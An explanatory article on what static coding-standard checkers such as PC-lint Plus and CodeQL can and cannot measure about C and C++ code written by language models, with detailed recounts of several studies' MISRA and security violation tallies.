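# Static analysis of AI-generated code: what coding-standard checkers can measure about model output

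## What is a coding-standard checker, and why run one on code a model wrote?

A static analyser, or checker, is a program that examines source code without running it and reports the places that match its rules. A coding-standard checker takes its rules from a coding standard, a published list of restrictions on how programmers may use a language, usually much stricter than the language itself. Each report is called a finding, and a finding against a coding-standard rule is called a violation. Companies that build cars, aircraft and medical devices have long run these tools on their engineers' code. Now that language models write a large share of new code, researchers and software vendors run the same tools on model output and compare models by the number of violations.

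The more familiar score for a programming model comes from tests. An evaluator gives the model a task, runs the resulting program on inputs with known answers, and reports the share of tasks solved. When the model gets one attempt at each task, that share is called pass@1. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of. A program can return the right answer on all of them, and so count as a success under pass@1, but still read past the end of an array on an input nobody tried. Tests also don't measure whether another programmer could safely change the code later.

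A checker needs no test cases, so it can be used on model output that arrives without any. It also covers branches that no test reaches. It takes few resources to run, and the same version with the same settings gives the same findings on the same file every time. MISRA (2020), in its guide to compliance with the best-known standards for C and C++, calls manual inspection alone "extremely time-consuming and error prone". IAR, a vendor of tools for embedded software, says that models learn from both compliant and non-compliant code, so they may reproduce the weaknesses of both.

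A checker cannot determine whether a program does its job. A function that returns the wrong constant can satisfy every rule in the standard. LDRA's *Getting to grips with MISRA C:2012* says that code with no violations is still poor code if it fails to fulfil its function. Violation counts therefore supplement tests but cannot replace them.

### How a checker works

LLVM's *Getting Involved*, a guide to writing new checks for clang-tidy, describes how this open-source C++ checker works. The tool first splits the text into tokens (names, numbers, operators) and runs the preprocessor, which expands macros and pulls in header files. It then parses the result into an abstract syntax tree, a nested structure with a node for every function, declaration, operator and constant. Each check supplies a pattern, the tool searches the tree for it, and the check's own code inspects every match and determines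 whether to print a warning. The guide's toy example, which resembles many real rules, matches all function declarations and warns about any whose name does not begin with "awesome_".

Here is a fragment that breaks one of them:

```cpp
bool below_limit(std::int32_t reading)
{
    const std::uint32_t limit = 100U;
    return reading < limit;
}
```

`reading` can be negative, but `limit` cannot. On a machine with 32-bit integers, C++ converts `reading` to the unsigned type before comparing the two, so −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 and `below_limit(-1)` returns false. Tests that use only 50 and 150 will pass. A checker can find the problem from the tree alone because every node has a type, so it can look for an operator with one signed and one unsigned operand. Rule 5-0-4 of the 2008 MISRA standard for C++ forbids implicit conversions that change signedness. MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rules and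 Directives* lists the matching rule in the 2023 edition as 7.0.5.

Other rules depend on what happens along the way through a program, and a pattern in the tree is not enough:

```cpp
std::int32_t scale(bool calibrated)
{
    std::int32_t factor;
    if (calibrated)
    {
        factor = 4;
    }
    return factor;
}
```

If `calibrated` is false, the function returns a variable it never set, so the result could be anything. This breaks Rule 11.6.2 of the 2023 edition, which forbids reading an object before the program has set it. A crude check that flagged every variable declared without a value would enforce a different rule (11.6.1, which is only advisory), and would also flag a correct function that sets `factor` in both branches.

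To tell the two cases apart, the tool has to follow values through the program, using a method that LLVM's *Data flow analysis* describes. The analyser represents the program as a graph of possible routes and carries facts along them. Here, `factor` is initialised only on the route through the `if`. Where the routes meet, the analyser merges the two facts into "maybe uninitialised", and since the next statement reads the variable, it reports a bug. With loops, it repeats the process until the facts stop changing, and it discards detail to make sure that they do. In LLVM's example, the analysis tracks up to three possible values for a variable, and beyond three it records only that the variable could hold any value.

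Merging routes can cause false alarms. Suppose a function sets `factor` only if `calibrated` is true, and later reads it only if `calibrated` is true. The program never reads an unset value, but an analyser that merges the two routes between those steps loses the link between `factor` and `calibrated` and may warn anyway. Some tools keep the routes separate for longer. According to LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer*, the tool of that name works path by path and across function calls, with symbols in place of unknown inputs. This precision takes computing time. MISRA says the available tools take anywhere from seconds to days to run, and that the fast ones are more likely to raise false alarms.

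### MISRA and the other rule books

MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, publishes guidelines for C and C++ in critical systems. Vector's *Coding and Security Guidelines*, from the maker of the checker PC-lint Plus, describes the use of MISRA's guidelines beyond cars, in aerospace, medical, industrial and railway software. MISRA's rules discourage constructs whose behaviour is undefined, depends on the compiler, or is easy to misread.

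MISRA has published two editions for C++, one in 2008 and one in October 2023 for the 2017 version of the language. The two editions use different categories. The total for the 2008 edition has been published as 226 rules, but the categories in SciTools' *MISRA C++ 2008* add up to 228, and Perforce's *MISRA C++:2008 Rule Enforcement* gives the same total. The figures for 2023 come from MathWorks' *Polyspace Support for Coding Standards*.

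| Category | MISRA C++:2008 | MISRA C++:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | – | 5 |
| Required | 198 | 124 |
| Advisory | 18 | 50 |
| Document | 12 | – |
| Total | 228 | 179 |

A team may never break a mandatory guideline. It may break a required one only with a documented deviation, and it should normally follow an advisory one. In the 2023 edition, mandatory guidelines use the word "must", required ones use "shall", and advisory ones use "should". Most of the twelve "document" items in the 2008 edition are duties to record something, such as the character set in use, and Klocwork's *MISRA C++:2008 rules* lists no checker for any of them.

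Most violation counts add required and advisory breaches together, so a total of 20 can mean 20 breaches of required rules, which need a signed deviation, or 20 breaches of advisory rules, which are recommendations.

Another coding standard, CERT C++, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, concentrates on coding patterns that attackers exploit, and MathWorks counts 163 entries in it. The C++ Core Guidelines, edited by Bjarne Stroustrup (the language's creator) and Herb Sutter, give general advice on writing modern C++ for any kind of software. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a catalogue of types of software weakness, not a coding standard, but many tools label their findings with its numbers.

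SonarQube, a widely used commercial checker, labels a finding a bug if the code is probably wrong, a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it, and a code smell if the problem makes the code harder to maintain. A study that reports a single SonarQube total combines all three types, so an overlong function counts as much as an injection flaw.

### Rules that no tool can always decide

MISRA divides its guidelines into rules and directives. A rule concerns only the source code, so a tool can in principle check it. A directive also involves something outside the code, such as design documents or requirements. Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement*, a vendor's table for the C standard, classes 21 of 221 guidelines as "not statically enforceable", and those 21 are exactly the directives. One of them requires a project to trace all its code to documented requirements, which a tool can't check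 from the code alone.

MathWorks counts 51 of the other 200 rules in the table as undecidable, meaning that no tool can guarantee a yes-or-no answer for every program. In MISRA C++:2023, 20 of 175 rules are undecidable.

MISRA's rule against reading a variable before setting it illustrates the difficulty. A function declares `x` without a value, passes its address to another function `f`, and then returns `x`. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what `f` does, and `f` may be in a different file.

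Having the other file helps in many cases, but even with every file available, no checker can always give the right answer. For any program P, one can write a function that declares a variable without setting it, runs P, and then reads the variable. This function breaks the rule if and only if P finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Rules about form don't have this problem, because a checker can determine from the text alone whether, for example, a `switch` statement has a default label.

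Klocwork nevertheless marks the rule on unset variables as "enforced", along with 192 others. In a vendor's table, "enforced" means only that the product has a check for the rule. Code may still break the rule when the check reports nothing.

MathWorks lists 65 of the 200 MISRA C:2023 rules as needing the whole program for a complete check. One of them requires that a name shared between files have exactly one definition. A model asked for a short program usually returns a single file, where some of the 65 rules have little or nothing to check, so this limit matters more for model output than for ordinary projects.

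### Why zero violations is not compliance

"MISRA compliant" describes a project and how its team worked. MISRA lists what a meaningful claim of compliance requires: a disciplined development process, the exact guidelines in force, the effectiveness of the enforcement, the extent of any deviations, and the status of code from outside the project. The team writes a plan showing which tool or manual review checks each guideline. At the end, it delivers a summary of the level of compliance with each guideline. MISRA also expects staff to be trained.

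So a source file that a chatbot has just written cannot be MISRA compliant, however clean it is. At most, we can establish that a particular checker, with a particular rule set, reported no violations. That may be a weak result because some checkers cover only part of the standard. Perforce's *MISRA C++:2023 Rule Enforcement* shows that Klocwork 2024.2 had checks for only 125 of the 175 rules, while Sonar's *MISRA C compliance* states that SonarQube covers all 179 guidelines.

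Compliant projects can also contain violations. MISRA's sample deviation record describes engine software that broke one required rule. The project's compiler turned the compliant form of a calculation into code so slow that the software would sometimes miss its deadlines, and the vehicle risked exceeding its legal limit for hydrocarbon emissions. The team leader wrote up the case, an engineering director approved it, and the violation stayed in the code under ten tracking tags. A checker run without the deviation record would count each of those places against the project.

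Teams may also adjust the rule set at the start. They can make an advisory guideline required or mandatory, or turn it off if they document the reason, but they cannot downgrade a required guideline.

It is not quite settled where AI-generated code fits in this scheme. MISRA's 2020 guide classes automatically generated code as "adopted code", which a project takes in from outside and often cannot modify, but the guide was written with modelling tools in mind. Parasoft, another tool vendor, advises teams to treat AI-generated code like human-written code and enforce the standard in full. That seems the better fit, since a team can edit AI-generated code or ask the model for a new version.

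### Wrong findings and harmless ones

A checker can report a breach where there is none. This is called a false positive, and the warning about `factor` in the function that tests `calibrated` twice is an example. A checker can also miss a breach, which is called a false negative.

A finding may also be correct but harmless. If the readings in `below_limit` come from a sensor that never returns a negative number, the function always gives the right answer. The implicit conversion still breaks the rule, so the checker is correct to report it. MISRA accepts that such cases exist. It writes of adopted code that a project can violate some guidelines "with impunity" under certain conditions, and that compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for quality. It still wants someone to review each violation.

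A checker's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the study counted as an error. The finding in `below_limit` is a true positive when judged against the rule, but a false alarm when judged against faults that a user could run into. Two studies could run the same tool on the same code and correctly report very different rates.

MISRA sorts a tool's messages into correct reports of a violation, reports of a possible violation, false reports, and reports of a real issue that breaks no guideline. It asks the team to investigate everything outside the first group. Studies of model-written code usually skip that step and count violations as the tool reports them.

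Some findings are wrong because the checker has not been updated to match corrections to the standard. In 2026 MISRA issued its first corrections to the 2023 edition. Camacho (2026), in *MISRA C++:2023 TC1:2026*, gives an example. Programmers often write `assert(false && "Unexpected case")` to mark a point that the program should never reach. The condition is always false, and Rule 0.0.2 advises against conditions that never vary. The corrections exempt this idiom, but an analyser without the update can still flag it. According to Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One*, the corrections add no new guidelines but may change what tools report. Two versions of a checker can therefore report different numbers of findings for the same unchanged file.

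## How does a model's output become a violation count?

A checker reads source files, but a model returns a message with some code in it. To get a violation count, a researcher chooses tasks, writes a prompt, collects replies, extracts the code, completes it so that it compiles, picks rules and compiler settings, runs the checker, decides what to do about duplicates, and adds up the violations. The choice made at each step can change the total, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

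### From a task to a file

The task determines which rules apply. A checksum, for example, is a short number that a sender computes from a message so that the receiver can detect damage in transit. Code that computes one is mostly shifts and bitwise operations on small integers, so the rules on integer conversion apply to nearly every line and the rules on inheritance or exceptions to none. For a task about a class hierarchy, the reverse would be true. A model that is careless with integers but careful with classes would therefore have many violations on the first task and few on the second.

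The wording of the prompt also affects the violation count. A request for "a program" usually produces a `main` function with sample data and printed results, while a request for "a function" may not, and every extra line can break a rule. If a prompt asks for compliance with "MISRA C++" without naming the edition, the model may follow either the 2008 or the 2023 edition, but the checker will apply only one of them.

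Next, the researcher samples the model and has to decide how many programs to collect for each prompt. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. The researcher should also record the exact model version, because a company can change the model behind a chat website without changing the site's name.

The reply then has to become a file. Models often put a function in one code block, a usage example in another, and explanation in between. Whoever builds the file must decide whether to include the usage example, because the checker will examine it too if it is there.

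The checker needs a complete file, with its `#include` lines and declarations, to parse the code. If the model returned only a function, the researcher has to write the rest, and those additions can create or prevent violations. For example, Rule 7-3-1 of MISRA C++:2008 allows little more than `main` and namespace declarations in the global namespace, so the function breaks the rule unless the researcher puts it inside a namespace.

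Some programs won't compile. The researcher can drop them, repair them, or check them anyway. The last option is risky because a checker may report less about a file it can't process, so a broken program could have a lower violation count than a working one. Vector's *Reference Manual for PC-lint Plus* classes syntax mistakes as errors, separate from warnings and milder notes. It cautions that suppressing errors can hide problems that make the analysis "incorrect or incomplete". Some errors are fatal. For example, Vector says that PC-lint Plus stops when it reaches an `#error` directive.

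### From a file to a number

In PC-lint Plus, a configuration file turns on the messages that correspond to a standard and adds the rule numbers to them. Vector lists 197 of the 228 rules in MISRA C++:2008 as supported, 19 as unsupported and 12 as impossible to check statically. A program can break any of the 31 unsupported or uncheckable rules without adding to its violation count.

Many of the messages that the configuration file enables are what Vector calls elective notes, which are off by default and do not necessarily indicate a deficiency in the code. They include the message for Rule 5-0-4, on implicit changes of sign. A researcher who ran the same tool on the same file with its default settings would therefore see none of these messages. New versions of the tool can also add checks. According to Vector, the 2025 SP2 release added a message for Rule 7.0.5, the 2023 counterpart of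 5-0-4.

The compiler settings determine which version of C++ the checker assumes and how large the integer types are. For example, Rule 5-0-6 forbids implicit conversion to a smaller type. A program that stores a `size_t`, the type C++ uses for lengths, in a 32-bit variable breaks this rule if the settings describe a machine where `size_t` has 64 bits, but not if they describe a 32-bit machine. The order of the options can also matter. Vector explains that PC-lint Plus processes them in sequence, so an option that suppresses a message has no effect on a source file named before it.

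A five-line program that includes the standard header `<vector>` brings in a large amount of library code that the model did not write. PC-lint Plus checks this code against MISRA C++ by default, but two options limit the checks to the project's own files.

The researcher can check each program separately or run the tool on all of them together. Vector says the tool makes two passes over the source by default and holds back some messages until it has information about a whole file or project. If twenty unrelated programs each define a function called `crc32` and the researcher checks them as one project, the tool may apply rules about duplicate definitions across them.

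The checker's output usually contains several findings about the same mistake. In an example on PC-lint Plus's MISRA C++ page, the statement `return abs(x) + abs(y);` breaks two rules, 5-0-3 and 5-0-6, because it converts an `int` to a 16-bit integer without a cast. One message can also map to two rules. Message 529, for an unreferenced local variable, counts as a violation of both Rule 0-1-3 (no unused variables) and Rule 0-1-4 (no variables with only one use). For the 2023 edition of MISRA C++, Vector maps the same message to only one rule. A researcher can therefore get three different totals from one report by counting rule violations, messages, or lines with at least one finding.

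Finally, the researcher adds up the violations. The total may or may not include those of advisory rules, and it may cover the sample code in `main` or only the code that the prompt asked for.

### Five chatbots and one checksum prompt

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) is a small study whose tables quote the line of code behind each violation, so readers can recount the violations by hand. The models it tested are long superseded, but the study is still useful as a counting exercise.

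Umer gave five free web chatbots the same prompt, which asked for C++ code that "implements popular Checksum algorithms" and is "100% compliant with MISRA C++ standard". The prompt did not name an edition of the standard. Umer took one program from each chatbot and used PC-lint Plus 2.2 to check it against MISRA C++:2008, the only MISRA C++ edition that version of the tool supported.

| Chatbot | Lines | Checksums implemented | Build | Rules broken | Violations |
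|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | CRC-32, Adler-32, Fletcher-16 | Failed, 2 errors | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 69 | Internet, Fletcher-16, CRC-32 | Succeeded | 8 | 18 |
| Copilot | 68 | XOR, CRC-32 | 2 warnings | 9 | 25 |
| Gemini | 65 | Modular sum, Fletcher-16, CRC-8 | Succeeded | 9 | 32 |
| Meta AI | 52 | CRC-8, CRC-16, Adler-32 | 3 warnings | 14 | 67 |

It is not clear which models wrote the programs, because the paper's method section lists GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its conclusion lists GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

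#### Twelve violations from one array

ChatGPT's program includes some sample data for trying out its functions (the comments are added):

```cpp
constexpr std::array<std::uint8_t, 8U> testData =
    {0xDE, 0xAD, 0xBE, 0xEF,   // above 127: two violations each
     0x12, 0x34, 0x56, 0x78};  // up to 127: one violation each
```

This array accounts for 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations. The 2008 edition gives each constant an underlying type, roughly the smallest type that can hold it. These constants lack the suffix `U`, so they count as signed. Storing them in an array of unsigned bytes changes their signedness, which breaks Rule 5-0-4 eight times. The four larger values don't fit in a signed byte, so their underlying type is a 16-bit integer, and storing them in a byte also breaks Rule 5-0-6, which gives the other four violations. These violations don't affect what the program does, since all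 eight values fit in an unsigned byte. Adding `U` to each constant should remove all 12.

Four of the other six are on one line at the end of `main`, which combines the three checksums and returns the result. Only two are in the checksum functions, and one of those is advisory and concerns operator precedence.

Umer notes that `main` is test code and belongs in a separate scope, but includes it in the totals. Without it, ChatGPT has 2 violations and DeepSeek 8, so their order reverses. DeepSeek loses only five, one for each letter of "Hello" in its sample data. Copilot falls to 19, Gemini to 24 and Meta AI to 47. (The paper's text places only 8 of Gemini's 10 sign violations in the core code, which would make its figure 22, but all ten of the lines it quotes look like checksum code.)

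Violations in the test code could reasonably be counted or excluded. A project would not normally ship this code, and the models weren't asked to write any tests. But they were asked for full compliance, and they included the tests anyway. A researcher should decide whether to count these violations before seeing which model benefits.

#### The letter U

Rule 5-0-4 accounts for 44 of the 155 violations in the study, more than any other rule. Most of the 44 are much less serious than the violation in `below_limit`, where a negative reading led to a wrong answer. For example, ChatGPT's Fletcher-16 function starts with `std::uint16_t sum1 = 0U;` and Gemini's with `std::uint16_t sum1 = 0;`. Both set the variable to zero, but PC-lint Plus reports only Gemini's line.

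Copilot never broke Rule 5-0-4, and the lines quoted from its program put a `U` suffix on their constants. Without this rule, Copilot stays at 25 violations, while Gemini drops from 32 to 22 and moves ahead of it. The order of these two programs therefore depends largely on the `U` suffix, though that isn't a reason to drop a required rule.

#### Lines, messages and rules

Meta AI's program stores its three checksums in variables and never uses them. PC-lint Plus issues two messages about each variable, one because nothing refers to it and one because nothing uses its last value. Vector links each message to two rules, so the three unused variables produce 12 violations. Counting each message once reduces Meta AI's total to 61 and Copilot's to 23. Gemini's program prints its results but gets two advisory violations for using plain `int` when it prints them.

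A single line can also break several rules. Gemini's `if (crc & 0x80)` breaks four, because it changes the sign of a value, applies a bitwise operator to a signed type, uses a number as a condition, and narrows that number to a `bool`. Writing `if ((crc & 0x80U) != 0U)` would address all four. If we count flagged lines instead of violations, Gemini has 22 and Copilot has 8.

| Way of counting | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Copilot | Gemini | Meta AI |
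|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 18 | 13 | 25 | 32 | 67 |
| Without test code | 2 | 8 | 19 | 24 | 47 |
| Without Rule 5-0-4 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 22 | 46 |
| Each message once | 18 | 13 | 23 | 32 | 61 |
| Flagged lines | 4 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 28 |

Meta AI is last in every row. ChatGPT and DeepSeek take the first two places, and Copilot and Gemini take third and fourth, but the order within each pair depends on the method.

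#### Different algorithms

The prompt called for "popular" algorithms without naming any, and no two chatbots implemented the same set, which affects their violation totals. A CRC (cyclic redundancy check) is often written as a loop that processes the data bit by bit with a shift, a test and an exclusive-or (XOR), and each of these operations can break several rules. In Meta AI's program, the CRC-16 function has 19 violations, while the Adler-32 function, which mostly adds, has 10. Copilot wrote only two algorithms, and one of them is a very simple checksum that XORs all the bytes together.

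But some algorithms appear in more than one program, and the quoted lines are enough to assign each violation outside `main` to a function. The results for these algorithms follow, with a dash where the chatbot did not write the algorithm.

| Algorithm | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Copilot | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher-16 | 1 | 3 | – | 7 | – |
| CRC-32 | 0 | 3 | 15 | – | – |
| Adler-32 | – | 2 | – | – | 10 |
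| CRC-8 | – | – | – | 14 | 18 |

This is a fairer comparison than the published totals, although it leaves only two or three programs in each row. ChatGPT has the fewest violations in both rows where it appears. The differences also depend on how each program implements the algorithm. DeepSeek's CRC-32 program reads from a prepared table, while Copilot's calls a helper function to reverse bit order. That helper contains 10 of the Copilot program's 15 violations. All of DeepSeek's violations for Adler-32, and two of its three for each of the other algorithms, are function parameters that could have been `const`.

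#### The winner that did not compile

DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations in the published ranking, but it failed to build, which Umer attributes to two programming errors. PC-lint Plus still reported findings in all three of the program's checksum functions and in its sample data, so the run did not stop at the start, but the errors may have hidden other findings. Anyone who needed a working checksum would have had to edit the program, which might have changed its count. If the study had accepted only programs that compile, ChatGPT would have ranked first.

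The checker also missed a violation in at least three of the programs. Rule 1-0-1 of the 2008 edition requires code to conform to the 2003 version of C++. ChatGPT's program uses `constexpr`, DeepSeek's uses `noexcept`, and Gemini's uses a range-based `for` loop, all of which were introduced in C++11. Strictly speaking, all three programs break a required rule, but their totals omit these violations because PC-lint Plus has no check for the rule. Umer also ran the tool in its C++11 mode, so it accepted the newer features.

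#### Asking for repairs

In a further experiment, Umer picked three rules that many of the programs broke (5-0-4, 7-1-1 and 5-0-10), gave the chatbots the text of each rule, and asked them to find and fix every violation of it in their programs. Added together, the results were:

| Chatbot | Violations of the three rules | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 19 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 7 |
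| Meta AI | 30 | 10 |
| Copilot | 9 | 3 |

Umer concludes that ChatGPT was the most consistent, but the same counting problem affects this result. ChatGPT's nine violations were on only two lines, the sample array and one return statement, while Meta AI's 30 were on 20 lines. ChatGPT therefore had an easier job, and its perfect score is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The results also cover only the rules in question, with no new total for each repaired program, so we can't tell from them whether a repair introduced other violations. Umer suspected that one did in a separate test, where Meta AI fixed only one of its three unused variables and returned the value without an explicit cast to `int`, which may break a conversion rule.

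### What one program per model can support

The study does support one general conclusion, that asking a chatbot for full compliance does not guarantee it. A single counterexample would be enough to show this, and even after the recounts, all five programs broke Rule 5-0-10, a required rule, in the checksum code itself. C++ widens a small integer before shifting it, and the rule requires the programmer to cast the result back immediately. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini all broke the rule in nearly the same line of Fletcher-16, where they combine two sums into one number.

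One program from each chatbot is not enough to rank the models, because two tries with the same model can also differ, and measuring that variation takes repeated sampling. Small incidental details in the code could have changed the published order. DeepSeek's sample data was the word "Hello", which produced one violation per letter. Using "Hello, world" instead would have added seven violations, raising DeepSeek's total to 20 and putting ChatGPT first with 18. If ChatGPT had put a `U` on its eight constants, as it did elsewhere in the program, its total would have been 6.

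Meta AI's last place is better supported, since its program comes last under every method of counting and in both of the shared algorithms it wrote. It's reasonable to suspect that the model was worse at following these rules, but that is still a guess from 52 lines of code, all about checksums. They provide no evidence about how any of these models handled classes, exceptions or memory, which many of the other MISRA rules cover.

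## What have checkers found in C and C++ written by models?

A larger study than Umer's did sample each model repeatedly. For *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, researchers gave 26 C++ tasks to four models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, with 20 runs per condition. If each run covered every task, that makes 520 programs per model in each condition. They took the programs that compiled and checked them against the complete MISRA C++:2023 rule set. (The study's abstract doesn't name the checker.)

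Without special instructions, the four models wrote code with 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines, or one or two in a 60-line program. One advisory rule dominated these counts. It discourages the built-in names of integer types, such as `int`, because their size depends on the compiler. C++ guarantees only 16 bits for an `int`, so a counter that works on a desktop can overflow on a small microcontroller. A name such as `std::int32_t` fixes the size. Since the rule is advisory, counting only violations of required rules would give a considerably lower figure.

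### Adding a few rules to the prompt

The researchers then took the rules each model broke most often, condensed them into brief instructions, and added the top three, five or ten to the prompt. Violations fell by 44 to 83%, and GPT-5 and o3 got down to 3.9 to 4.5 per thousand lines of code. The models also broke fewer of the rules that were not in their prompts.

These reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the "with list" and "without list" labels within matched pairs of results many times and counts how often a difference at least this large appears. For every model, that happened less than 1% of the time.

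But when one rule dominates the count, a single instruction, such as "write `std::int32_t` instead of `int`", can produce much of the reduction even if the model follows no other rule better. If the researchers chose the listed rules from violations on these same 26 tasks, the lists might also help less on tasks where other violations are common.

The pass rate fell significantly in two cases, for GPT-4.1 with its list of three rules and for o3 with its list of ten. The researchers advise starting with three or five rules and adding more only if the compile and pass rates hold steady. That is sensible, although GPT-4.1 had no significant drop with five or ten rules, which doesn't fit the idea that longer lists do more damage. Four models and three list lengths make twelve combinations, so one of the two drops could be due to chance unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

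### Six models on two embedded tasks

*Comparative Analysis Of The Commonly Used Code Generated By Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a technical report from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, tested C instead of C++. Six chatbots and coding assistants each wrote two programs three times in December 2025. Öztop checked the 36 files against MISRA C:2012 with PC-lint Plus 2.0, the tool Umer used for the checksum study. The totals exclude violations in the test code.

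The prompts were much more specific than Umer's. The easier one asked for CRC16-IBM, a 16-bit checksum, and gave the polynomial, the starting value and the bit order. It also ruled out a lookup table, so every model had to write the same kind of loop. The harder one asked for an encoder for COBS (Consistent Overhead Byte Stuffing), which removes the zero bytes from a packet so that a zero can mark its end. An encoder splits the data at each zero and puts a byte in front of each piece to give the distance to the next zero. Öztop's test data, with its correct encoding, was:

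```text
data:      45 00 00 3C 1A 00 40 06 BB 00 12 34
encoded:   02 45 01 03 3C 1A 04 40 06 BB 03 12 34
```

Both prompts demanded code that was "fully MISRA C compliant with no violations". The table gives totals over three runs.

| Model | CRC16 violations | CRC16 working at first try | COBS violations | Of these, required | COBS working at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
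| Gemini | 1 | 3 of 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 | 9 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 of 3 | 29 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 6 | 1 of 3 | 29 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 3 of 3 | 46 | 8 | 2 of 3 |

Some of the model versions Öztop tested are uncertain. Öztop lists "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", which does not match any Claude model available in December 2025, and names Gemini 3 Pro in the method section but Gemini 2.0 Flash in the references.

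On COBS, Claude had the fewest violations, but two of its three encoders gave wrong output. ChatGPT's three all worked but had about five times as many violations. Öztop suggests that Claude may be "over-optimizing" for the coding standard at the expense of the algorithm. The CRC16 results are evidence against this, because Claude had the most violations of any model on that task and all its programs worked. The sample is also small, with three runs per model. If ChatGPT and Claude were equally reliable, four successes in their six COBS programs would split three to one by chance 40% of the time.

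The prompt may have contributed to Claude's failures. Öztop reports that the two encoders added extra zeros. The prompt named zero as the delimiter but also required output without zeros, and a programmer could reasonably have ended the packet with a delimiter. If the extra zeros were at the end of the packets, Claude misread the specification but implemented the algorithm correctly.

The prompt asked only for an encoder, but ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote decoders, which gave them more code in which to break rules. Öztop argues that ChatGPT looks significantly better after allowing for this, but also that unrequested code is a liability in a safety-critical project because somebody has to review and certify it. The report doesn't give line counts, so readers can't adjust for the extra code themselves.

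The order also changes if we count only required rules. GitHub Copilot moves up from a tie for fourth place to a tie for second, and ChatGPT drops from third to fifth. Of the 132 COBS violations, 100 were advisory, and 68 of those were breaches of Rule 15.5, which says that a function should have a single exit. The generated code often returned early when a buffer was full or a pointer was null. Öztop attributes this to the public C code in the models' training data, where early returns are normal.

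#### Clean code and correct code

In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues built C tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They counted only the programs that both complied with MISRA C:2012 and solved the task, so a broken program couldn't score well just by breaking few rules. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored close to zero on this measure before further training.

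*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026), a larger study, also found that the model with the cleanest code was not the one with the most correct code. It tested nine open models on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 languages, including C and C++. Yi-Coder-9B-Chat had the highest mean correctness, at 23.64%, but Gemma-2-27B-IT had the highest pass rate on lint checks (basic static checks) across all the languages. Compile errors made up 63% of the failures. The models were already old when the study appeared, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

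### Security checkers

MISRA checkers cover many kinds of rule, but some tools look only for security weaknesses. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran three of these tools on C and C++ code from ten models. They turned example code from the CWE catalogue of weaknesses into 84 programming tasks. For instance, one CWE example fails to erase a password from memory, so the matching prompt asks for a program that reads a password into a buffer and then clears it. These tasks give a model more chances to write insecure code than ordinary work would.

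Each model did every task twice, once with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and once with a prompt that described the model as good at writing secure code. The table shows the share of files in which CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, found at least one weakness.

| Model | Plain prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 30% |
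| CodeGemma 7B | 26% | 35% |
| Codestral 22B | 24% | 24% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 23% | 17% |
| Granite Code 3B | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 14% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 5% |
| All ten | 22% | 22% |

Overall, the security prompt made no difference. Unchecked return values, the most common weakness, fell from 241 to 181. But CodeQL's count of data copied into a buffer without checking its size rose from 59 to 68, and buffer findings from CodeShield, a small open-source checker from Meta, rose from 52 to 70. The security prompt contained only praise and no rules, whereas the MISRA prompts that cut violations by 44 to 83% specified exactly what each model should change. This probably explains much of the contrast, though the two studies used different models and tools.

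Llama 2 appears safest in the table, but it returned code for only 62 of the 84 tasks under the security prompt. CodeQL can't analyse C and C++ files that don't compile, and Llama 2, CodeLlama and Gemini had the most of these. Such files still count towards the total, so they lower a model's percentage of vulnerable files.

#### Counting labels

Shahid and colleagues also compared models by the number of distinct CWE entries in their code. Mistral had the most under the plain prompt, with 18. But CodeQL can attach several CWE labels to one finding, so a single mistake can add several entries to a model's total. For every model, the four entries about file paths (CWE-22, 23, 36 and 73) have identical counts, which suggests that a single check produced all four. The counts for the two entries about mishandled return values match almost exactly, as do those for three entries about buffers.

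The labels also affect how much the tools seem to agree. CodeQL reported 38 CWE entries across the study, Snyk Code (a commercial security checker) reported 13, and CodeShield reported 3. No entry appeared in all three lists, and CodeQL shared three with Snyk Code and two with CodeShield. Some of the low overlap is due to coverage, since CodeShield has 23 rules for C and C++. But the tools may also have flagged the same line under different labels. CodeShield's most frequent label was CWE-119, a general entry for memory access outside a buffer, and Snyk Code's was CWE-122, a specific kind of buffer overflow that falls under CWE-119. Comparing the flagged lines would have measured agreement better.

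The published Snyk Code results also appear to contain a copying error. The row for vulnerable files repeats CodeQL's numbers exactly, so it lists 28 vulnerable files for Gemini under the plain prompt, although Snyk Code found nothing in any of Gemini's code.

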